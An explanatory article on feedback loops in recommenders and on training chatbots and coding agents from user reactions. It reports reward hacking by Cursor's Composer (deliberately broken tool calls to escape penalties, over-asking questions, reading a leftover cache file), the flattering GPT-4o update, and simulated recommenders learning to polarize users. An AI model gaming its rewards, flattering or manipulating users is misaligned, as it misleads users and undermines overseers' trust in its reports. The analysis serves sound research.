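Even if every user rates every answer honestly, the ratings cover only the answers the system has shown. Imagine a chatbot with two styles of answer, A and B, each of which pleases 60 percent of users. The developer tries each style on ten users, and by luck A pleases six and B only four. If the system then always uses the style with the higher average, it will switch to B only if an unlucky run takes A's average below 40 percent, and the chance of that is under 4 percent. Otherwise, A's average will settle near 60 percent, B's will stay at 40, and the system won't collect the ratings needed to show that B is just as good.

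A style that pleases 60 percent of users will please four or fewer of the first ten about 17 percent of the time, so a bad start like B's is not rare. An early overestimate, by contrast, corrects itself. If B had pleased eight of its first ten users, the system would have kept showing it, and its average would have fallen toward 60 percent.

*Exposure bias* is the error that arises when what a system shows users determines which items can receive feedback. Recommender systems are especially prone to it because they show each person only a handful of videos, songs or products out of millions. Persuading more users to respond doesn't remove the bias. Propensity weighting doesn't remove it either when the system never shows an item, because that item has no chance of being rated.

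Recommenders can create a second loop, in which the items they show change what people want. This differs from exposure bias, which can occur even if everyone's tastes stay the same.

### A reminder to go to sleep

One short-video platform came across exposure bias by accident while trying to discourage late-night use. It had celebrities record short videos telling people to rest, and raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report that late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

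The proposed explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed those users any, so it collected few reactions that could have corrected the estimate. The campaign supplied those reactions, and the recommender kept showing related videos afterwards.

Random assignment makes it clear that the campaign increased use. Why it did is less certain, because the platform didn't randomize whether the recommender could learn from the campaign. Some users may have got into the habit of staying up. But their feeds also shifted toward related content, which a change of habit alone wouldn't explain as easily.

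### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Exposure bias can also make people's behavior more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared, and every user picked one item based on their own taste and the item's rank in the recommendations.

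The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, based on overall popularity, the items' attributes, the choices of a user's friends, or patterns in everyone's past choices. For comparison, they added one that recommended at random and an ideal one with full information about every user's tastes. They either trained the recommenders once after 50 rounds or retrained them after every round from the tenth onward.

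To measure similarity, they paired each user with the user whose profile in the recommender was closest and calculated how much their choices overlapped. After a single round of training, the pairs became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, then returned to that level. With repeated training, the overlap kept growing for every recommender except the random one, without a corresponding increase in how much users liked their choices. The users who benefited least from the recommendations generally showed the most similarity beyond the ideal level.

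These results depend on assumptions about how people choose. In the simulation, a user would pick the tenth-ranked item over the first only if it appealed more than six times as much. Chaney and colleagues found the same pattern with other assumptions about the effect of rank. The simulated users also knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's value to them before choosing it, so recommendations could do little to improve their choices. People can't judge a film that accurately before watching it, so real recommendations may be more useful than the simulated ones.

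The loop also biases tests of new recommenders. If a company tests a new system on records of what people chose under the old one, the test will favor systems that resemble the old one. The MovieLens ratings, which many researchers use, come from a site that recommends films based on other users' ratings, so methods that work the same way will probably do well on them.

### When tastes change too

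*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes can change. In its simulation, a user who clicks on an item becomes slightly more interested in it, and a user who sees it without clicking becomes slightly less interested. For some items the effect is reversed, as with a joke that gets less funny with repetition. Interested users are also more likely to click, so strong interest tends to grow and weak interest tends to shrink. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that the system shows indefinitely will at some point move arbitrarily far from its starting level.

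In one set of simulations, recommenders chose 5 items out of 100, 5,000 times in a row. All except the one that chose at random soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the five items that reinforced themselves most. Random recommendations also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly. The recommender that knew how strongly each item reinforced itself changed them fastest.

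Whether this happens to real people depends on whether something, such as boredom or life offline, pulls their interests back. In a simpler version of the model, the next level of interest is a constant plus the current level times a multiplier. Interest settles at a finite level if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, and generally grows without limit if it is above 1.

### Retraining on tastes the system has changed

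*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar condition for systems that retrain on data they have influenced. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a news app chooses how sensational its headlines should be. People who have never used the app want a level of 0.4, but users get accustomed to what they see. If the app's current level is $x$, its users want

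$$0.4 + 0.5x$$

The developer sets each new version to the level that users of the previous version wanted. Starting from 0.4, the level rises to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75, and each update halves the remaining distance to 0.8. At 0.8, users want what they are getting, so retraining changes nothing. This point is *performatively stable*, meaning the model has the smallest possible error on the data its own use produces.

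If the constant is $a$ and the multiplier is $s$, the stable level is $a/(1-s)$. With a multiplier of 0.2, the headlines would settle at 0.5, close to the 0.4 that people originally wanted. With 0.9, they would settle at 4, ten times what people originally wanted. Above 1, they would become more sensational with every version.

For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

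$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how strongly the error function curves, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. In the news app, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

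If the condition fails, there may be no stable point. Suppose drivers use a road whenever an app puts the chance of a traffic jam below 50 percent, and avoid it otherwise. A low forecast then causes a jam and a high forecast prevents one, so a model that retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between 0 and 100 percent forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such sudden changes in behavior are common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold.

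### Stable and optimal models

A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest error after accounting for its effect on the data. For the news app, the stable and optimal levels are both 0.8, where the app predicts its users' wishes perfectly on average. But "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. The developer would see no sign that people who had never used the app want headlines half as sensational.

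The two points can also differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to two groups of users. Without the influence of predictions, one group would click on 70 percent of political videos and the other on 30 percent. Suppose each prediction pushes a group's click rate further from 50 percent, by a fifth of the prediction's own distance from 50. Retraining then settles on predictions of 75 and 25 percent, which match the click rates they produce.

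The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions of 83 and 17 percent, while the groups click on 77 and 23 percent. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because people whose behavior is closer to certain are easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't produce this model, since each round treats the latest data as fixed. A system that could learn from its own influence on users might find it.

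Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever was deployed before. This assumption poorly describes someone whose tastes reflect years of using an app. Researchers have used systems that plan over many steps to study lasting changes.

### Rewards for making users easier to satisfy

A recommender that must predict clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, for example by driving away those who are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes.

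A recommender rewarded only for immediate clicks has no incentive to give up a click today to make its users more predictable tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training procedure can create this incentive even if the objective stays the same. In one test, a learner chose between two actions in every round. Cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately but earned it a full point in the next round, so a learner that ignored the future should never cooperate. Basic learners behaved as expected. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperating learners had often collected more points, so this procedure copied them.

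A company may do something similar without intending to if it trains a recommender only on immediate clicks but then releases whichever version has the highest engagement after a month. That comparison would favor versions that had changed users in ways that increased their engagement.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site where reading about a topic increased readers' interest in it and satisfied readers came back more often. Copying the best learners made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers tried moving the learners between groups of readers so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple test but not on the news site.

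In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a system the explicit long-term goal of maximizing total clicks over 30 recommendations. The system could recommend left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles. Simulated users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own, a reaction that some research on social media has found.

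Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article shown raises the user's left-wing click rate by a tenth, up to a ceiling of 75 percent. (The size of this effect is invented.) If the system shows 30 left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, it gets less than one click from those seven but about 17 from the 23 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of about 18. A system that chose each article only to maximize the chance of the next click would never start with the right-wing articles.

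The trained system learned this kind of strategy. It first tested users' leanings, then showed them mostly articles they disliked, and in the second half showed them articles from their own side. It treated new simulated users with clear political leanings the same way, but it didn't use this polarizing tactic on the centrist, on whom it had no effect.

The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a system can learn to exploit such an effect where one exists. The manipulative strategy also earned just slightly more clicks than a simple rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a safer one was almost as good. The small difference also suggests that a company might lose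 little by avoiding manipulation.

### Estimating changes in taste before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking for such effects before release. A company would train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their tastes. It would then compare the predicted tastes with users' initial tastes and with the tastes they would develop if they saw random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

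The researchers tested this on simulated users. The table gives the value of the items users chose, measured first by their tastes at the time and then by the two comparison standards.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
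| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-term engagement looks best by the usual measure, but only because it changed what users liked. The items they chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The system that counted only immediate engagement also changed tastes, though less, so a short horizon doesn't fully prevent such changes. The penalty greatly reduced the change, but engagement was about 30 percent lower than with the unpenalized long-term system.

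These figures come from tests in which the researchers knew exactly how users' tastes changed. A real company would have to estimate this, and the estimates may make the system that most needs checking look better than it is. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term system on a learned model of users, the total of the three scores was 7.17 under that model, but the true total was 3.36. The learned model still correctly ranked the penalized system higher.

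They also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that manipulation would be rewarded. The penalty applies to welcome changes as well as harmful ones, because someone who comes to love chess through a recommendation has also moved away from their initial tastes.

### Evidence from real people

In the largest set of experiments on YouTube-style recommendations, slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people.

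In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from sets of four. Some participants got sets in which three of the four videos agreed with the one they had just watched, while others got an even split. The slanted recommendations affected which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their political attitudes. In the fourth experiment, participants watched sequences that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and the effects on attitudes were again minimal.

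In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average. The recommender didn't retrain on their choices, so the experiments tested only one step of the feedback loop. Liu, Hu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

Audits of YouTube also suggest that users' own choices play a large role. Liu, Hu and colleagues review research which found that people often reached political videos through links on other sites, and that viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already. When automated accounts followed one recommendation after another, the videos became only slightly more extreme. Accounts that began with an extremist viewing history and switched to moderate videos soon received moderate recommendations.

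A recommender can lead users away from political content. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that recommendations starting from videos about Taiwan's election and the South China Sea quickly shifted to unrelated entertainment.

An audit can record what a platform recommends, but it can't easily separate the recommender's effect from the supply of content. If extreme videos appear often, the recommender may be favoring them, or there may be many of them to recommend. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), which examined YouTube's news recommendations during France's 2022 presidential campaign, acknowledges this problem.

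One approach is to estimate what a neutral recommender would have shown. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compared the Republican skew in its automated accounts' feeds with the skew that views, likes and similar counts alone would predict. But earlier recommendations influence those counts, so the benchmark may already contain some of the bias it is meant to detect.

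The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from X, where Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). There were 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no change in which party people supported.

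Switching the algorithm off had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to users continuing to follow conservative activists they had started following because of the algorithm. This could also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect from turning off the algorithm, since participants had already used it for years. It also makes the algorithm's influence harder to separate from users' own choices, because an audit would attribute reading posts from followed activists to users' choices even if they had discovered those activists through the algorithm.

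The results from YouTube and X are compatible. The X experiment lasted weeks instead of minutes and involved a different algorithm. Its effects were far smaller than the runaway changes in some simulations, and the experiment doesn't show that these effects fed back into the recommender and grew.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on what a platform rewards and how much people see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combined simulations with experiments in which hundreds of people used rankings that changed in response to their activity. It concluded that rewarding engagement and personalizing rankings both increase extremism and polarization. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), language models played the users, and recommendations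 increased polarization. However, much of the comparison was between users who saw more posts and users who saw fewer, and the gap narrowed when both saw the same number.

### Random exploration

The direct remedy for exposure bias is to keep showing options that don't currently look best. If the chatbot used style B in a random 5 percent of conversations, B would get about 50 more trials in the next 1,000. If 30 of those succeeded, B's average would rise from 40 to 57 percent, leaving little reason to avoid it.

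Users lose nothing from this if B is as good as A. If B actually pleased only 40 percent of users, the 50 trials would leave about 10 more people dissatisfied than A would. A chatbot's developer might accept that for a difference in tone, but shouldn't show people medical answers it believes are worse.

Detecting small differences takes far more data. If A pleases 60 percent of users and B pleases 58 percent, the developer would need about 5,000 ratings of B to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If B is used in 5 percent of conversations and every user responds, collecting those ratings would take 100,000 conversations. If only one answer in a thousand got a rating, it would take 100 million.

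Some methods explore more efficiently by giving a bonus to options with few trials. One that Jiang and colleagues tested adds to each item's average a bonus that shrinks as people see the item more often. In the example, this method would show B again after showing A about six more times.

Exploration reveals what people respond to, which may not be what is good for them. The sleep reminders corrected the recommender's estimate of how much people liked celebrity videos, and people then spent more time on the app at night. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, adding a little randomness to a system that already had an accurate model of the user's interests made those interests change faster, because it uncovered items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the change. Combining continual exploration with a steady supply of new items worked best, because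 the system then didn't have to show any one item too often.

### Held-out users

The news app's developer can't learn from exploration alone that people originally wanted a level of 0.4. Once the headlines have settled at 0.8, randomly chosen users will say in a survey that they want 0.8. The developer needs a *holdout group*, a random set of users who go without the system's recommendations for a long period. They might get a chronological feed or an older version of the recommender instead. If their tastes develop differently from everyone else's, the recommendations are a likely cause.

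The experiment on X suggests that the group should consist of new users. People who had used the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it, so turning it off didn't return them to their earlier state. An established platform may have few people left whose tastes it hasn't influenced.

Holdout groups also have to be kept long enough to show delayed effects. A test that ended with the week of sleep reminders would have missed the weeks of higher use that followed. In the meantime, the company withholds what it believes is the better product from some customers and loses revenue from them. The comparison also becomes harder to interpret, because an older recommender gets worse as new content appears.

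The recommender still affects these users indirectly, because their friends use the normal feed and video creators adapt their videos to whatever the recommender promotes. Some of the group will also find the plainer feed dull and leave. If the company compares only those who stay, selection bias returns, because people who put up with a worse feed for a year probably differ from those who don't.

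## What happened when chatbots and coding agents were trained on user reactions

A recommender system chooses among videos or songs that other people made, but a chatbot writes its own answers. Training a chatbot on user reactions can therefore change its tone, how readily it disagrees and how soon it tries to end a conversation.

### Meta AI and the habit of saying goodbye

Before using hearts to train Meta AI, Han and colleagues checked how well their reward model could predict them. They took ten versions of the assistant that Meta had tested on live users. None had been trained directly to earn hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers averaged the reward model's scores for its answers. The correlation between these averages and the changes in how often live users gave hearts was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. With only ten versions, the true correlation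 could plausibly be as low as 0.80. Even a correlation that low would help Meta spot, before release, an update that would earn fewer hearts.

The reward model was much worse at judging quality. It seemed poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues advise against approving a release based on its scores without separate checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each training prompt, the model wrote four answers and was updated toward the one with the highest score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

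| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted change in hearts | – | +18% | +33% |
| Actual change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the milder version and 16 percent for the stronger one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so the gap between the scores is more informative. If the stronger version scored 0.25 points lower on every prompt, the formula implies that annotators would prefer the version without hearts about 56 percent of the time. That is a real loss, but smaller than readers might assume from the 16 percent figure.

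The predicted increases in hearts are both within the live test's margins of error, about 1 to 19 percent for the milder version and 19 to 37 percent for the stronger one. So users did leave more hearts, and the training hadn't simply found answers that fooled the reward model. But some of the behavior that earned those hearts made the assistant worse.

The clearest example was the assistant's habit of saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they sign off. A goodbye therefore helps predict hearts whether or not it pleased anyone, but the correlation is a serious problem for training because the assistant can say goodbye before the user has finished.

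Choosing the best of several answers can quickly make a rare phrase more common. If each answer has a 0.72 percent chance of containing "bye", about 2.8 percent of sets of four will contain at least one that does. If training always chose an answer with "bye" when there was one, a single round could roughly quadruple the rate. The match with the figure in the table is a coincidence, because the real training went through thousands of steps, answers with "bye" weren't always chosen, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

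The stronger version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with another farewell. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in the stronger version, but the milder one still said "bye" almost three times as often as the version without hearts. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as how else they could help. In a sample comparing the milder version with the original, the higher-scoring reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting.

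Goodbyes explain little of the 28 percent increase, though. If messages with "bye" still earned twice as many hearts as the average, a 2.1-percentage-point rise in their share would increase total hearts by only about 2 percent. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone, especially since the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Blocking the word "bye" would have left most of the change in place.

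The researchers had guarded against a better-known problem, in which training on ratings makes answers longer, but they had no similar check for goodbyes. They checked that the reward model's scores were only weakly correlated with length (0.10), and average answer length changed by no more than 2 percent.

They also tested whether it mattered that a heart rates one answer instead of comparing two. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, randomly kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. But annotators had labeled every answer in this experiment, so the labels didn't cluster at the ends of conversations. The timing of the hearts was probably a bigger problem than their format.

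Meta's remedy was to try several weights and keep the weight on hearts low. Han and colleagues also propose a better remedy, which they hadn't yet tested. In their training, each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so helpfulness didn't count on the prompts used to train for hearts. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the same answer scores high on helpfulness. A farewell could then earn that reward after a user has signed off, but not in reply to a greeting.

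Such a rule would depend on how well the helpfulness model judges conversations. It also wouldn't show whether people come back. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to stay. They report no retention figures for the three versions, so we don't know whether getting more hearts also meant keeping more users.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

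OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including that the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

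The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change "may have played a part". The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

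An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and three changes shift the balance toward flattery by 1, 1 and 1.5 points. If the developer tests each change separately, the candid answer scores higher in every test. With all three changes combined, the flattering answer scores half a point higher. OpenAI had tested many of its changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

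Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a more definite explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Neither account compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs ratings, so it's unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

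It's also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, despite collecting them for years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, described thumbs ratings as one of the ways OpenAI teaches its models to follow its principles. Both could be right if OpenAI had used the ratings before but first made them a separate reward signal in this update.

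Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the company's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested that flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. He called the question understudied, in a remark quoted in the newsletter Interconnects.

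This is plausible, because someone who shares a poem or a business plan has a personal stake in the verdict, unlike an annotator reading the same exchange. Thumbs ratings almost always come from the person who wrote the prompt. If Schulman is right, even a representative sample of users would reward flattery, so correcting for selection bias wouldn't help.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's engineers had produced many candidates for the update and tested the best few on live users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the standout version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

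OpenAI also asked Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, to try HH. A member of the team said that it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. But none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery, even though its guidelines told models not to flatter users and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh the testers' impressions against favorable numbers, and they relied on the numbers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

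HH's success with test users doesn't necessarily conflict with the complaints after its release. The A/B test averaged the reactions of everyone in the trial, while the complaints came from users Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's most vocal. People who enjoyed the compliments had little reason to protest. People in the trial may also have taken the praise at face value, which became harder once others were posting examples of ChatGPT praising absurd ideas. The backlash therefore doesn't show that most users disliked the update. OpenAI withdrew it because it judged the behavior harmful, and polling satisfied users wouldn't have settled whether it was.

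### What OpenAI changed

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by editing ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The restored version, called GG, also had problems with flattery. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. A rollback removes an unwanted behavior only if an earlier version without it is still good enough to use.

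A company can also remove the reward behind a habit too late to help the next model. In 2026, OpenAI dealt with models that mentioned goblins and gremlins too often. The cause this time was a reward the company had designed, not user ratings. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor.

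After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, honesty and reliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on trials and, in some cases, run an early trial with users who sign up to give feedback. These volunteers will be another unrepresentative sample, but they may explain problems that can't be expressed in a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

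OpenAI has explained less about what it now does with thumbs ratings. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Neither statement specifies whether thumbs ratings are still a reward signal, or how much they count. According to its help page on data use, OpenAI can still train on rated conversations.

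In the August statement, OpenAI also said that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That measure wouldn't have stopped HH, which did well on daily returns. People may come back to a chatbot because it solves their problems or because it tells them they are brilliant, and return rates alone don't show which.

The commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

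### How Cursor's agent filtered its own training data

User reactions are a more reliable check on code than on conversation, because a program that doesn't work will usually annoy its user no matter how politely the agent presents it. Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, partly on how users respond. In each cycle, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor collect billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from use of the current version, turn users' responses into rewards and update the model. They release the update if automated tests show no significant regression. A cycle takes only about five hours, so almost all the data come from the version being trained. This makes training less likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps than if the data were older.

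In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Such a call could be a technical fault, but Composer began to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Because those examples were discarded, it avoided the bad reward.

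Suppose a completed task earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1 point. On a task that Composer completes 20 percent of the time, an honest attempt scores an average of −0.6. A broken tool call scores 0 because Cursor discards the example. Composer therefore scores higher on average by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50 percent.

Training can encourage a behavior that never appears in the training data. Composer's failed attempts do appear there, and each one makes similar attempts less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 1, so the alternatives become more likely, including broken tool calls, which never receive a penalty. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer as breaking the calls deliberately, but this process would produce the same result without any intention.

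Discarding these examples also makes the agent look better than it is. For example, an agent that completes 90 percent of 50 easy tasks and 20 percent of 50 hard ones completes 55 of the 100. If it breaks its tool calls on every hard task, only the easy ones remain in the data, and its recorded success rate rises to 90 percent even though it now completes only 45 tasks. This is selection bias in which the model's behavior, rather than the users', determines which results are missing.

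Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would then lose a full point, so even an attempt with a 20 percent chance of success would be better than making one.

The second problem involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged it from asking too much. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward function, though they don't explain how.

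Meta's training made its assistant ask fewer questions, because people rarely react to a question with a heart. Cursor's reward had led to more questions, since asking one was a safe way to avoid a penalty. Neither reward measured whether the question was necessary.

Avoiding risky edits can also make the A/B results misleading. If an agent attempts only changes it will almost certainly get right, a larger share of its edits will stay in the code even if it helps with fewer tasks. The share of surviving edits is therefore useful only alongside the number of edits made and tasks completed.

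### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in training on live use, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores data. But they also think cheating is harder to get away with there than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their code to work, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report.

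Cursor's experience with simulations offers some support for this. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor, 2026) describes training on a large set of coding tasks in environments that imitate real sessions as closely as possible. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explained that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and will then try tricks to get a better reward there. Cursor also found unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, some of which asked the model to rebuild a deleted feature of a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, which would not help a customer who wants a feature nobody has written yet.

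But real users didn't correct either of the problems that Jackson and colleagues describe. The users who got broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded those examples, so their annoyance couldn't affect training. In the case of the clarifying questions, staff noticed the fall in edits. Cursor's researchers also caught problems in simulated training. When Composer 2 began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, they added rewards to discourage such behavior.

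Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want. User feedback can reveal this mismatch only if users notice the fault and the company records their reaction. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour, which is long enough for users to notice code that crashes, but perhaps not a security flaw like the one in Hilel and colleagues' experiment. If users missed the flaw, the code would stay in the program and count as a success.

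Users also don't protect against behavior they enjoy, as the GPT-4o update showed. The claim is therefore most convincing for faults that appear quickly and that nobody likes.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours without supervision, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Users would then catch more delayed faults, but it would be harder to work out which of hundreds of steps caused them. Chatbot feedback has a similar problem when a user leaves a heart at the end of a conversation, because it doesn't show which answer the user liked.

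### Thumbs up for conversations that may mislead people

Anthropic has published evidence about which conversations a company would reward if it trained directly on thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. They looked for three kinds of disempowerment potential, concerning users' beliefs, moral judgments and personal decisions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that neighbors are persecuting them, declare the user's partner toxic, or write every message the user sends to a love interest.

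Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. This was true for all three kinds and across topics, so it isn't simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

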